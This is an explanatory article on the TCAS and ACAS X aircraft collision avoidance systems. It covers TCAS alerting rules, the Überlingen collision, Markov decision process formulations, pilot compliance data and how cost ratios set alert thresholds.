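# ACAS X: collision avoidance alerts computed from probabilistic models and costs

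## How TCAS chooses an advisory, and why its rules were hard to change

ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) is a family of systems that give pilots a manoeuvre to fly when another aircraft is about to come dangerously close. Its designers intend it to succeed the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which aviation authorities require on large airliners worldwide. Both systems track nearby aircraft by radio and issue short cockpit instructions, such as "climb, climb". Engineers wrote the TCAS rules by hand and adjusted them over several decades. For ACAS X, engineers model how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and assign each outcome a cost based on how bad it would be. A computer then finds the instruction with the lowest expected cost for every situation and stores the results in a table. Separate versions exist for airliners, large and small unmanned aircraft,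 and helicopters.

### The last layer of separation

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes collision avoidance as the last of three layers of protection, needed only when the other two have failed. The first layer is airspace design and flight planning. For example, eastbound aircraft cruise at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones. In the second layer, during the flight, air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft three to five miles apart horizontally or 1,000 ft apart vertically. Where no controller is in charge, pilots look out of the window for other aircraft. Collision avoidance covers roughly the final minute before a possible collision. It runs on board and independently of the ground, so that a controller's mistake does not disable it.

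After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, airlines and authorities began looking for an onboard collision avoidance system. Collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 led the US Congress to require one. Airlines began flying with TCAS in 1990, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) made such systems compulsory worldwide from 2003.

### From tracking to instruction

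The aircraft that carries the system is the ownship, and the aircraft it might hit is the intruder. About once a second, TCAS sends a radio query to the intruder's transponder, the device that answers radar. The delay of the reply gives the distance, and the reply usually contains the altitude. The intruder's direction is much harder to measure accurately, so TCAS advises only vertical manoeuvres.

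TCAS issues two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory (TA) warns the crew that another aircraft is near ("traffic, traffic") but does not advise a manoeuvre. A resolution advisory (RA) instructs the pilot to climb, descend, level off or stay within a range of vertical rates. According to *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007), the TA comes 20 to 48 seconds before the predicted collision and the RA 15 to 35 seconds before it, with longer times at higher altitudes. After an RA, the pilot should disconnect the autopilot and fly the advised rate by hand.

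To decide whether to alert, TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines at the aircraft's present speeds. It divides the distance between the aircraft by their closing speed to get the time to closest approach, and divides their altitude difference by their vertical closing speed to get the time until they reach the same altitude. Engineers call each time tau. TCAS alerts only if both are below a threshold.

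A test based only on time fails in some geometries. An intruder that overtakes very slowly can get close while tau stays large, so the rules also set a fixed distance within which the horizontal test is met whatever the value of tau. A fixed altitude difference serves the same purpose for aircraft that are close in height but hardly converging. Another filter suppresses RAs against intruders that will pass well to the side.

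Once an RA is due, TCAS selects its sense, up or down. It simulates a standard climb and a standard descent, each with a 5-second delay for the pilot to react and then a 0.25 g acceleration to 1,500 ft/min, and assumes the intruder continues in a straight line. TCAS normally picks the sense that gives the larger vertical gap at closest approach. But if that sense would take the ownship through the intruder's altitude, and the other would give enough separation without crossing, TCAS picks the other.

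TCAS then selects the advisory's strength. It simulates each vertical rate that fits the chosen sense, using the same pilot delay and acceleration, and picks the one that disturbs the flight least while still reaching a required separation.

### One encounter in numbers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, publishes the thresholds in its booklet on TCAS II, the version that issues RAs. Between 10,000 and 20,000 ft, a TA needs a tau below 45 seconds, an RA needs a tau below 30 seconds, and the required vertical separation is 400 ft.

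Suppose an ownship climbs at 1,500 ft/min, or 25 ft per second, towards an intruder flying level at 15,000 ft. They approach head-on at a combined 480 knots. The TA sounds when they are six nautical miles apart, 45 seconds from meeting. At four nautical miles, 30 seconds remain. (The fixed-distance correction would make the alert slightly earlier.) The ownship is now at 14,300 ft, 700 ft below the intruder, and will reach the intruder's altitude in 28 seconds. Neither time exceeds 30 seconds, so the RA is due. If the ownship kept climbing at the same rate, it would pass 50 ft above the intruder.

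The standard climb changes nothing, since the ownship is already climbing at that rate. The standard descent puts it more than 1,000 ft below. The sense is therefore down, and the strength follows from the options in that direction:

| Instruction | Position at closest approach | At least 400 ft? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit climb to 2,000 ft/min | 50 ft above | No |
| Limit climb to 1,000 ft/min | about 155 ft below | No |
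| Limit climb to 500 ft/min | about 350 ft below | No |
| Level off | about 535 ft below | Yes |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | about 1,045 ft below | Yes |

The pilot receives an instruction to level off. If the intruder also carries TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one aircraft goes up and the other down. If both units select the same direction at once, the aircraft with the lower transponder address keeps its choice and the other switches.

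The logic repeats its projections every second and can change the advisory. A strengthening increases the required vertical rate, up to 2,500 ft/min, and a reversal changes the vertical direction. The engineers allowed the pilot only 2.5 seconds to react to these later advisories because they expected an already alerted pilot to react faster.

### What the record shows

Real collisions are rare, so safety analysts use near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically at the same time. The risk ratio is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. Drawing on earlier simulations, Katz and colleagues report that TCAS cuts the risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries it (a risk ratio of roughly 0.125) and about 62 when both carry it and both crews respond (roughly 0.016).

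In simulations of European airspace, Kuchar and Drumm obtained a risk ratio of about 0.02 when both pilots followed their RAs and 0.23 when one did not. A crew that ignores its RA seems to leave the pair no safer than if its aircraft had carried no TCAS, though this is a loose comparison of figures from different simulations.

Pilots often don't respond as the rules assume. Kuchar and Drumm also examined climb RAs that a radar near Boston had recorded over eight months in 2005 and 2006. Only 13% of responses began within 5 seconds and reached 1,500 ft/min. In 63% of cases the pilot moved in the right direction but responded later or less strongly, and in 24% the pilot moved in the opposite direction. Some of those pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and judged the RA unnecessary, and they may well have been right, but the logic's projections were still wrong.

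TCAS also gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder, and it issues no resolution advisories within about 1,000 ft of the ground. The FAA's safety studies found that TCAS would cause some near mid-air collisions, though the total with TCAS was less than a tenth of the total without it.

### Alerts between aircraft that were safe

Most RAs in the United States occur while everyone is following normal procedures. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, break down recorded RAs from busy terminal areas as follows:

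| Situation | Share of RAs |
| --- | --- |
| Visual separation of 500 ft vertically | 51% |
| Airport traffic pattern | 15% |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 12% |
| Controlled separation of 1,000 ft vertically | 6% |
| Other | 16% |

The largest group arises because an airliner under air traffic control in the United States may legally pass 500 ft above or below a light aircraft flying by visual rules, while the altitude threshold for an RA is at least 600 ft. Olszta and Olson (2011) point out in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* that any such pair that also passes the horizontal test will set off an RA, however well both pilots fly.

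The 1,000 ft cases arise because TCAS projects each aircraft's path in a straight line. An aircraft climbing at 2,500 ft/min and now 1,200 ft below level traffic would reach the traffic's altitude in 29 seconds. Its crew may intend to level off in the next 200 ft, but TCAS doesn't receive the cleared altitude, so it issues an RA.

ICAO calls an RA unnecessary when there was no risk of collision. It is less clear whether unnecessary RAs do much harm. Olszta and Olson studied 36,689 RAs from five US terminal areas and found that about 80% of those linked to 500 ft or 1,000 ft separation required little or no change of path. The designers had chosen the thresholds so that level aircraft 500 ft apart would get a reminder to hold their vertical rate in case one of them suddenly moved, so TCAS was arguably working as intended. But Kuchar and Drumm, among others, worry that frequent alerts in safe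 situations distract crews and teach them to distrust the system, and the Boston responses give this worry some support.

As early as 1992, the Flight Safety Foundation reported on an interim review of TCAS that listed alerts from parallel runways and advisories issued when separation existed. Engineers responded by revising the rules. Version 6.04a, in 1993, was meant to reduce nuisance alerts at low altitude and during level-offs, and version 7.0, in 1997, added the filter for intruders passing well to the side.

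### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a DHL Boeing 757 and a Russian Tupolev 154 were cruising at 36,000 ft over southern Germany on a collision course, after a series of errors at the air traffic control centre. Forty-three seconds before impact, the controller told the Russian crew to descend. Before the controller had finished speaking, TCAS issued the crew an advisory to climb. The DHL crew received an advisory to descend and followed it. The Russian crew followed the controller and descended too. TCAS then strengthened its advisories to "increase climb" for the Russian crew and "increase descent" for the DHL crew. About 35 seconds after the first advisories, the aircraft collided over the town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

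A reversal might have saved them. Had TCAS switched the Russian aircraft to a descent and the DHL aircraft to a climb, each crew would probably have complied, since the Russians were already descending and the DHL pilots were obeying their RA. Kuchar and Drumm explain why version 7.0 did not switch. Four conditions had to hold:

- the aircraft with the lower transponder address had to start the reversal;
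- the projection had to show too little separation if the crew followed the current RA;
- the projection had to show enough separation after a reversal;
- the aircraft had to be at least 100 ft apart vertically.

The Russian aircraft, a Tupolev, had the lower address. Its current RA was a climb, so its TCAS assumed it would climb and calculated, until the last few seconds, that it would clear the 757. The Tupolev was actually descending. Giving the DHL aircraft the lower address would probably not have helped. Its TCAS would have projected the collision, but the two aircraft stayed within 100 ft of each other vertically throughout, and the 100 ft rule, which engineers had added to prevent reversals just as aircraft crossed, would have blocked a reversal.

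According to FlightGlobal, the crew of a Japan Airlines 747 had already come within metres of a DC-10 from the same airline in 2001, after initially following a controller instead of their RA. The two aircraft carried 677 people.

Researchers working for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, proposed two changes to the logic. It would compare the ownship's recent vertical movement with its RA and project the actual movement if the two disagreed, and it would no longer apply the 100 ft rule. These changes would have produced a reversal at Überlingen whichever aircraft had priority. Eurocontrol estimated that situations of this kind occurred more than fifty times a year in Europe and could cause a collision about every four years.

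Version 7.1 adopted the reversal fix and also changed an alert. In version 7.0, the alert to reduce a climb or descent was "adjust vertical speed, adjust", and some pilots had increased their rate instead. Version 7.1 replaced every such alert with "level off, level off", even where a smaller reduction would be enough.

### Why a small change took six years

The industry standard for version 7.1 came out in June 2008. According to Holland and colleagues, it took nearly six years to develop and validate, though it made only a small number of changes. Much of that time was spent finding out what other effects the changes had.

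The reversal fix increased vertical separation in 92% of the simulated Überlingen-like encounters where it altered the outcome. It turned a near mid-air collision (NMAC) into a miss in 22% of them and a miss into an NMAC in 2%. Nobody could have predicted the 2% from the text of the rule. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which does much of the FAA's analysis of TCAS, generated 500,000 sample encounters to assess version 7.1 as a whole. It included an appendix to confirm that a minor change to the green arc on the pilot's display did no harm in encounters between two aircraft. The laboratory also analysed about 8.4 million simulated encounters in a separate stress test.

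The rules were hard to change because many of them use the same few quantities. For example, lowering the altitude threshold from 600 ft to 450 ft would prevent RAs between level aircraft 500 ft apart. But suppose that 20 seconds before they meet, the upper aircraft starts descending at 1,500 ft/min towards the other's altitude. If the lower aircraft's pilot has had no RA, TCAS allows 5 seconds to react and projects about 335 ft of separation from a standard descent. If the pilot already has an RA, it allows 2.5 seconds and projects about 400 ft, roughly the required amount. So the change that removes a needless alert in one encounter leaves a standard descent short of the required separation in another, which can alter the advisory's strength and direction and, through the data link, what the other crew hears.

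*Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) mentions a recent correction to the part of the TCAS logic that estimates when horizontal separation might be lost. The correction caused "unanticipated ripples" elsewhere in the logic. The paper also reports that the rules contained parameters that engineers had tuned to varying extents, and heuristics whose justification had been lost. Engineers who don't know why a rule exists cannot easily tell what removing it will break.

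TCAS had a more basic weakness than the individual patches addressed. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) attributes it to the deterministic model at the core of TCAS, which predicts one path for each aircraft and one response from the pilot. The reversal fix dealt with one way a pilot could depart from that prediction but left the model in place.

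### The proposal to compute the logic

In the 2000s, several researchers suggested basing alerts on probabilities. A 2010 report for Lincoln Laboratory by Mykel Kochenderfer, James Chryssanthacopoulos, Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez set out how to do this for TCAS. The FAA's TCAS Program Office, which had begun formal research on a successor in 2009, funded the work.

Researchers proposed that engineers stop writing alerting rules and instead build statistical models of how aircraft move, how pilots respond and how sensors err. Engineers would also set the cost of a collision relative to that of an alert. A computer would then find the advisory with the lowest expected cost in every situation. When the airspace or the sensors changed, engineers would update the models and rerun the computation.

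The report did not recommend any particular logic for use in aircraft, and it demonstrated the method on a deliberately simple problem with one intruder and two possible RAs. It also acknowledged that engineers might not be able to make sense of the computer's output directly, whereas they can at least read a rule, even one whose purpose is forgotten. Regulators would then have to trust the models and the method that produced the output, in addition to the simulations and flight tests they already required.

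## Describing an encounter as a decision problem

A computer can look for the least costly advisory only after engineers have stated the encounter as a mathematical problem. ACAS X uses a type of problem that mathematicians have studied since the 1950s, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has four parts:

- a set of states, each a complete description of the situation at one moment;
- a set of actions;
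- for every state s and action a, the probability T(s, a, s′) that the next state will be s′;
- for every state and action, an immediate cost C(s, a).

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Solving the MDP means finding the policy with the lowest expected total cost, and in ACAS X that policy is the alerting logic. "Markov" means that the probabilities can depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

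Several earlier, simpler designs estimated the chance of a conflict and chose a manoeuvre that kept it below a threshold. In *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems*, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos object that these designs ignore the effect of delaying the manoeuvre. It is often better to wait a second or two and see which way the intruder goes. An MDP accounts for delay because the expected cost of "no advisory" includes the advisories that the system could still issue later. In *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues had already tried the approach on drones, for which engineers would otherwise have had to write separate logic for each combination of aircraft and sensor.

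### States and actions

*Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) defines a research version of the vertical logic. Once a second, the system either issues no advisory or chooses an RA. The first RA can only be a climb or a descent at 1,500 ft/min. After that, the system can end the advisory, reverse it, strengthen it to 2,500 ft/min, or weaken a strengthened one. This version leaves out milder RAs such as "do not climb". According to Katz and colleagues, the airliner version, ACAS Xa, uses the same set of vertical advisories as TCAS.

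Five variables make up the state:

- the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship;
- the ownship's vertical rate;
- the intruder's vertical rate;
- the previous advisory;
- tau, which here means the time left until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, that is, until they are within 500 ft of each other horizontally.

The state includes the previous advisory because it affects how the aircraft will move. Suppose two aircraft are level at the same altitude with 8 seconds to go, and pilots take exactly 5 seconds to react to a first RA. If the system issued a climb advisory 4 seconds ago, the ownship starts climbing in one second and gains about 135 ft in the time left, enough to avoid an NMAC. If the system issues its first climb advisory only now, the ownship gains about 35 ft. The other four variables are identical in the two cases, so a state without the previous advisory would break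 the Markov restriction. The costs also depend on the previous advisory, because "descend" is a first alert in one case and a reversal in the other.

If the pilot's response delay is fixed, the state must also count down the seconds until the pilot acts. The advisory variable then has 23 possible values: one for no advisory, five for each of the two initial RAs, and three for each of the four later RAs, to which the pilot reacts after 3 seconds.

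### Folding the horizontal motion into tau

The list of variables leaves out distance, speed and direction, although these determine whether the aircraft will meet. Describing the horizontal motion directly would require three variables in place of tau: the distance between the aircraft, their relative speed, and the angle between the relative velocity and the line to the intruder.

The difficulty is size. The computer works on a grid of discrete values, and the number of grid points multiplies with each added variable. The grids published in 2011 work out as follows:

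| Part of the problem | Grid | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative altitude | ±1,000 ft in steps of 100 ft | 21 |
| Ownship vertical rate | ±2,500 ft/min in steps of 250 | 21 |
| Intruder vertical rate | ±2,500 ft/min in steps of 250 | 21 |
| Advisory and countdown | | 23 |
| All vertical variables together | | about 213,000 |
| Tau | 0 to 40 seconds in steps of 1 | 41 |
| Vertical variables with tau | | about 8.7 million |
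| Distance, relative speed and angle | | about 730,000 |
| Vertical and horizontal variables in one grid | | about 155 billion |

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos avoid the last row by treating the encounter as a partially controlled MDP, in which the actions affect only some of the variables. They make three assumptions. First, an RA does not change the horizontal motion. Second, until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, the costs depend only on the vertical variables and the advisory. Third, the problem ends when the aircraft lose horizontal separation, with a final cost equal to the cost of an NMAC if they are within 100 ft vertically and zero otherwise.

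If these assumptions hold, the horizontal motion matters only because it decides when the problem ends. Engineers can therefore solve two small problems separately. One gives the expected cost of each advisory in each vertical state for each value of tau, by a calculation that works backwards from tau = 0. The other gives, for each horizontal state, the probability that the aircraft will lose separation in exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on up to K seconds, and the probability that they will not lose it within K seconds at all. In flight, the system combines the two:

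$$J(s,a) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} D_k(s_u)\,J_k(s_c,a) + D_{>K}(s_u)\,J_{>K}(s_c,a)$$

Here s_u is the horizontal state, which the system cannot control, and s_c is the vertical state, which it can. D_k is the probability that the aircraft lose separation in k seconds, and J_k is the expected cost of advisory a if that happens. The subscript >K covers the case where they stay apart longer than K seconds. The total is the average of the J terms, weighted by the D terms.

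The two grids together have about 9.4 million points, roughly 1/16,000 as many as the single grid. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos estimate that this reduces storage from more than 1 TB to 500 MB.

This simplification makes the result only approximately optimal, because each J_k assumes that the time to loss of separation is known and falls by one second every second. In reality the aircraft can still turn, for example when a pilot sees the intruder and turns away. Ending the problem at tau = 0 is also wrong for two aircraft that fly nearly parallel and stay within 500 ft of each other for many seconds. The researchers corrected this by letting the calculation run for five more one-second steps at tau = 0.

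Using a range of possible times also changes how often the system alerts. TCAS uses a single value of tau, which overstates the danger from an intruder that will pass to the side. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tested their logic with both methods in simulated encounters based on recorded radar tracks, with realistic sensor errors. With a single value, the logic alerted in 39% of encounters and had 3.4 NMACs per 100,000 encounters. With probabilities for the possible times, it alerted in 20% and had 7.0. TCAS alerted in 50% and had 14.3. Whether fewer alerts justify the additional NMACs depends on the costs assigned to each.

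For the ACAS X versions that advise turns, the roles are swapped and tau is the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

### How the intruder moves

The transition probabilities have to account for everything the intruder might do. In the research version, the intruder's vertical acceleration each second is drawn at random from a zero-mean Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 3 ft/s², about a tenth of the acceleration of gravity. The ownship's vertical acceleration is modelled the same way until its pilot starts to follow an RA.

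Under this model, small random accelerations add up, so the altitude of an intruder that is level now will have a standard deviation of about 55 ft after 10 seconds and about 285 ft after 30. Two level aircraft that are 300 ft apart vertically and 30 seconds from losing horizontal separation have roughly a 15% chance of ending up within 100 ft of each other vertically if nobody intervenes, whereas a straight-line projection always gives 300 ft of separation.

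To turn the bell curve into probabilities on the grid, the computer replaces it with five sample combinations of accelerations for the two aircraft. It calculates where each combination leads and divides that combination's probability among the surrounding grid points, giving the most to the nearest.

The Gaussian model does not represent pilots' intentions. The airliner described earlier, which is climbing at 2,500 ft/min and whose crew intends to level off within 200 ft, has to lose its whole vertical rate in about 10 seconds. Crews do this every day, but the model treats it as almost impossible because the change is more than four standard deviations from the average. A larger standard deviation would make the maneuver more probable, but would also make the model predict more erratic motion for every level aircraft.

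To test how much this matters, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos optimized one version of the logic for a standard deviation of 8 ft/s² and ran it in encounters where the true value ranged from 0 to 15. It did better than TCAS throughout, though those encounters still came from the same kind of model. They then used encounters from a separate model, fitted to nine months of radar data, in which aircraft change course and vertical rate much as real ones do. At its best setting, the logic left about 0.9 NMACs per 1,000 encounters, compared with 11 for TCAS, with about the same number of alerts. They had tried several settings on those same encounters, so 0.9 is probably somewhat too low, but the difference from TCAS is large.

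### When the pilot responds

The first research versions kept the TCAS assumption that a pilot begins to respond exactly 5 seconds after a first RA. Logic optimized under that assumption never issues a first RA with less than 5 seconds to go, because the pilot would respond too late for it to have any effect.

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, replaced the fixed delay with a random one. A pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance of starting each second, which they set at 1/6. The delay then follows a geometric distribution. The first chance comes at the moment of the RA itself, so the probability that the pilot has started within d seconds is

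$$1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{d+1}$$

| Seconds after the RA | Fixed delay: has responded | Random delay: has responded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 31% |
| 3 | 0% | 52% |
| 5 | 100% | 67% |
| 10 | 100% | 87% |

The average delay is still 5 seconds, but half the pilots respond within 3 seconds, and about one in eight has not responded after 10. Once the ownship is climbing at 1,500 ft/min, each second of delay has reduced its separation by 25 ft.

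The geometric distribution also simplifies the computation because the chance of a response in the next second doesn't depend on how long the pilot has already waited. The state only has to record whether the pilot is following the advisory, with no countdown to the response. In the simpler of the two versions that Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer built, this cuts the advisory variable from 23 values to 13.

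For later advisories, the chance that the pilot responds rises to 1/4 per second, an average delay of 3 seconds. The two versions differ in what happens when the pilot doesn't respond to a new advisory at once. In the first, the pilot stops following any advisory, while in the second, the pilot keeps following the old one, which takes 49 values to describe. The second assumption makes the optimized logic reverse its advisories in a wider range of situations, because the pilot may keep descending for a few seconds after a "climb" advisory.

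### Testing the two assumptions against each other

The researchers then optimized the logic three times, once for the fixed delay and once for each random version. They tested the three resulting logics and TCAS 7.1 in 500,000 simulated encounters with each kind of pilot. The intruder had no collision avoidance system, and the ownship's sensors were perfect. The table gives NMACs per 100,000 encounters. The alert rate, in the last column, did not depend on the kind of pilot.

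| Logic | Pilots with fixed delay | Random delay, old advisory dropped | Random delay, old advisory kept | Encounters with an alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimized for fixed delay | 5.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 11.5% |
| Optimized for random delay, old advisory dropped | 5.9 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 12.9% |
| Optimized for random delay, old advisory kept | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 13.0% |
| TCAS 7.1 | 11.3 | 26.9 | 20.6 | 47.5% |

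The logic optimized for a fixed delay does well when pilots respond as the model assumes, but its risk rises by as much as 142% when they don't. The logic in the second row has almost the same risk as the fixed-delay logic with punctual pilots and about half the risk with the least predictable ones. It issues about 1,400 more alerts per 100,000 encounters, or some 200 for each NMAC it avoids with the least predictable pilots, and these extra alerts don't reduce risk with punctual pilots.

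The standard error averaged about 10% of each estimate, so the difference between 5.8 and 5.9 is well within the error, while the difference between 14.0 and 7.2 is probably real. The comparison with TCAS is harder to interpret because the three computed logics strengthened their advisories roughly three to five times as often as TCAS did. TCAS also has milder RAs that the research version lacked, which may explain part of TCAS's high alert rate.

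A more serious limitation is that the simulated pilots came from the same models the researchers used in the optimization. All of them would eventually follow the RA, at exactly the advised rate. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos acknowledge that neither random version includes a pilot who manoeuvres against the advisory, does something else entirely, or responds with unusual strength, and they suggest building a better model from radar recordings.

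### What pilots do

Recordings show that pilots often do not follow RAs. In the 2005–06 data from Boston, pilots moved in the opposite direction after 24% of climb RAs. The FAA has since collected more than 700,000 encounters with RAs from a network of 22 radars, most near large airports. Londner and Moss's *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* cites an earlier US study that found compliance with 41% of climb RAs and 59% of descend RAs. That study used a lenient test, counting a pilot as compliant if the aircraft reached 400 ft/min in the right direction within 15 seconds, although the RA asks for 1,500 ft/min. Under the geometric model, more than 90% of pilots in level flight would meet this standard.

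A larger European survey covers twelve months and nine million flight hours in the continent's core airspace. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, classify 38% of RAs as followed and 58% as either not followed or flown in the opposite direction. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, puts the share flown in the opposite direction at 34%. Compliance was markedly better twelve seconds after the RA, but crews were still not flying almost a third of RAs correctly.

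The European and US figures are not directly comparable, because the European scoring is stricter. The full report, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), checks responses at 8 and 12 seconds. The scoring method in *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* compares the aircraft's vertical rate with the standard response and allows an error of 300 ft/min, so an aircraft in level flight would need to be climbing at roughly 1,150 ft/min 8 seconds after a climb RA. A pilot who starts 3 seconds late fails, though such a delay is ordinary in the geometric model.

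Low compliance is also less dangerous than it appears, because most RAs occur between safely separated aircraft and US crews may disregard an RA if they have the intruder clearly in sight. Crews on a real collision course may well respond more often than average, but the overall percentages don't measure this.

Londner and Moss tested whether it is good enough to use the same average probability of pilot compliance for every encounter. Using radar recordings from 2008 to 2016, they estimated how the probability varies with the circumstances of the encounter. They then simulated dangerous encounters twice, first with a separate probability for each encounter and then with the average for all of them. Using the average underestimated the risk of collision, because pilots are unlikely to comply in some dangerous encounters. The data covered only first RAs to climb or descend, about 31% of the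 recordings. The radars measured each aircraft's position only every 4.6 seconds, so the study did not measure how quickly or strongly pilots responded.

ACAS X still uses the simpler description. In 2025, Katz and colleagues described the system with the same Gaussian accelerations for the intruder and geometric delay for the pilot as the 2011 research. Some manufacturers are trying to change the pilot's response instead. Airbus offers a function that helps crews follow an RA through the autopilot and flight director, and a short, fixed delay may be the better model for aircraft that have it.

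## Setting the costs, and how they fix the alert threshold

Engineers can use recorded flights to estimate how aircraft and pilots behave, but they have to choose the costs themselves. The simplest cost function has two terms. In their 2010 report, Kochenderfer and colleagues assigned a cost of 1 to an encounter that ended in an NMAC, a smaller cost λ to one in which the system issued an RA, and the sum if both happened. They note that nobody had previously evaluated TCAS with a single measure of this kind. Analysts had measured collision risk and unnecessary alerts separately, which did not establish how many alerts were worth issuing to prevent one NMAC.

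A year later, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos had logic that could strengthen and reverse its advisories, so they added costs for doing so. They published one set of values for a simplified model in which the aircraft approach head-on. For the model with horizontal motion, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos cut the alert cost to a tenth and kept the rest:

| Event | Cost, head-on model | Cost, model with horizontal motion | What the cost discourages |
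| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NMAC | 1 | 1 | Dangerously close passes |
| Alert (first RA) | 0.01 | 0.001 | Alerts in encounters that would stay safe anyway |
| Strengthening | 0.009 | 0.009 | Demands for a steeper climb or descent |
| Reversal | 0.01 | 0.01 | Changes of direction |
| Each second without an RA | −0.0001 | −0.0001 | Keeping an RA after the danger has passed |

Every other cost is a fraction of the cost of an NMAC. A strengthening costs slightly less than a reversal because it requires a less severe manoeuvre. If the system issues an RA, strengthens it and then reverses it, the total cost is 0.029 under the head-on values, equal to that of a 2.9% chance of an NMAC.

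The negative cost in the last row is a reward. Without it, an RA would add no further cost once issued, and minimizing cost would give no reason to withdraw it. The reward accrues every second that no RA is in effect, so a 20-second RA forfeits 0.002, twice the alert cost in the model with horizontal motion. When the researchers cut the alert cost tenfold, the full cost of a 20-second RA therefore fell only from 0.012 to 0.003. In a later experiment they set the reward to one millionth, at which the length of an RA barely affects its total cost.

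In a million simulated head-on encounters, the logic with an alert cost of 0.01 reversed its RAs 9,569 times, compared with 197,315 times for TCAS 7.1. It strengthened them more than twice as often as TCAS. The costs alone can't explain the difference, because strengthening and reversing have almost the same cost. TCAS was at its most sensitive setting in these encounters, and it probably often alerted before it was clear which aircraft would end up higher.

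These are research values, not the costs of the certified system. *ACAS X* (Rosenkrans, 2014) reports a talk in which Michael Castle, an engineer working under contract to the FAA, gave example values of −1 for an NMAC, −0.01 for an alert and 0.0001 for being clear of conflict. The signs are opposite to those in the earlier papers because he counted gains and they counted costs. At that time, the FAA expected to need about four more years to finish the standard, and the list of costs had already grown. *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) mentions several costs added as a result of operational assessment and tuning.

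### When an alert is worth its cost

A stripped-down case shows how the costs determine when the system alerts. Suppose the system has a single chance to alert, now or never, and the only costs are C_N for an NMAC and C_A for an alert. Let p₀ be the probability of an NMAC without the alert and p₁ the probability with it. Doing nothing has an expected cost of C_N p₀. Alerting has an expected cost of C_A + C_N p₁, because the system pays for the alert in any case and an NMAC may still happen. Alerting is therefore the cheaper choice when

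$$p_0 - p_1 > \frac{C_A}{C_N}$$

The system alerts only when doing so lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than the alert cost divided by the NMAC cost. Only this ratio matters, so multiplying both costs by the same factor doesn't change the threshold.

Here is the rule with an invented NMAC cost of 1 and an invented alert cost of 0.01, which the last line halves:

| NMAC probability without alert | With alert | Alert cost | Expected cost of no alert | Expected cost of alert | Alert? |
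| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.011 | No |
| 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.006 | Yes |

With a collision cost of 1 and an alert cost of 0.01, an alert that cuts the collision risk from 0.008 to 0.001 isn't worth issuing, even though it removes seven-eighths of the risk. If the alert cost is halved to 0.005, the alert is worth issuing in the same encounter.

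Adding the cost of the alert even when an NMAC follows is a modelling choice. Kochenderfer and colleagues mention earlier work by Winder and Kuchar, who gave every encounter with a collision the same cost whether or not the system had alerted. The choice makes little difference at these values, since an alert that reduces the risk from 0.03 to 0.005 would have an expected cost of 0.01495 under Winder and Kuchar's approach instead of 0.015.

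Whether to alert depends on how much the alert would reduce the risk of collision, not on how high that risk is. An alert that comes too late for the pilot to act on isn't worth any cost, even if a collision is certain.

Engineers can also write the rule as a threshold on the risk itself, if they know how much of the risk an alert removes. Suppose an obeyed alert removes 80% of it. The drop is then 0.8 p₀, and with costs of 1 and 0.01 the system should alert when p₀ exceeds 0.01 / 0.8 = 0.0125, or one chance in 80. If pilots obey only half the time, and otherwise fly on as if nothing had happened, the average alert removes 40% of the risk and the threshold doubles to 0.025. In general,

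$$p_0 > \frac{C_A}{C_N \, e \, q}$$

where e is the share of the risk that an obeyed alert removes and q is the share of pilots who obey. The 41% compliance recorded for US climb RAs would put the threshold at about 0.03, which is probably too high for a real emergency.

The less reliably pilots follow alerts, the higher the collision risk must be before alerting has a lower expected cost than staying silent, because an ignored alert incurs the same alert cost as any other but prevents nothing. The formula leaves out pilots who manoeuvre the wrong way. Including them would raise the threshold further wherever their manoeuvres add risk.

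Signal detection theory describes how an observer should decide whether a noisy reading contains a signal. The best criterion for answering "yes" depends on how common signals are and on the costs of a miss and a false alarm. The alert rule has the same form, with the base rate reflected in p₀ and the costs setting the level that p₀ must reach. The base rate affects p₀ because the model gives a lower NMAC probability when dangerous movements are rare.

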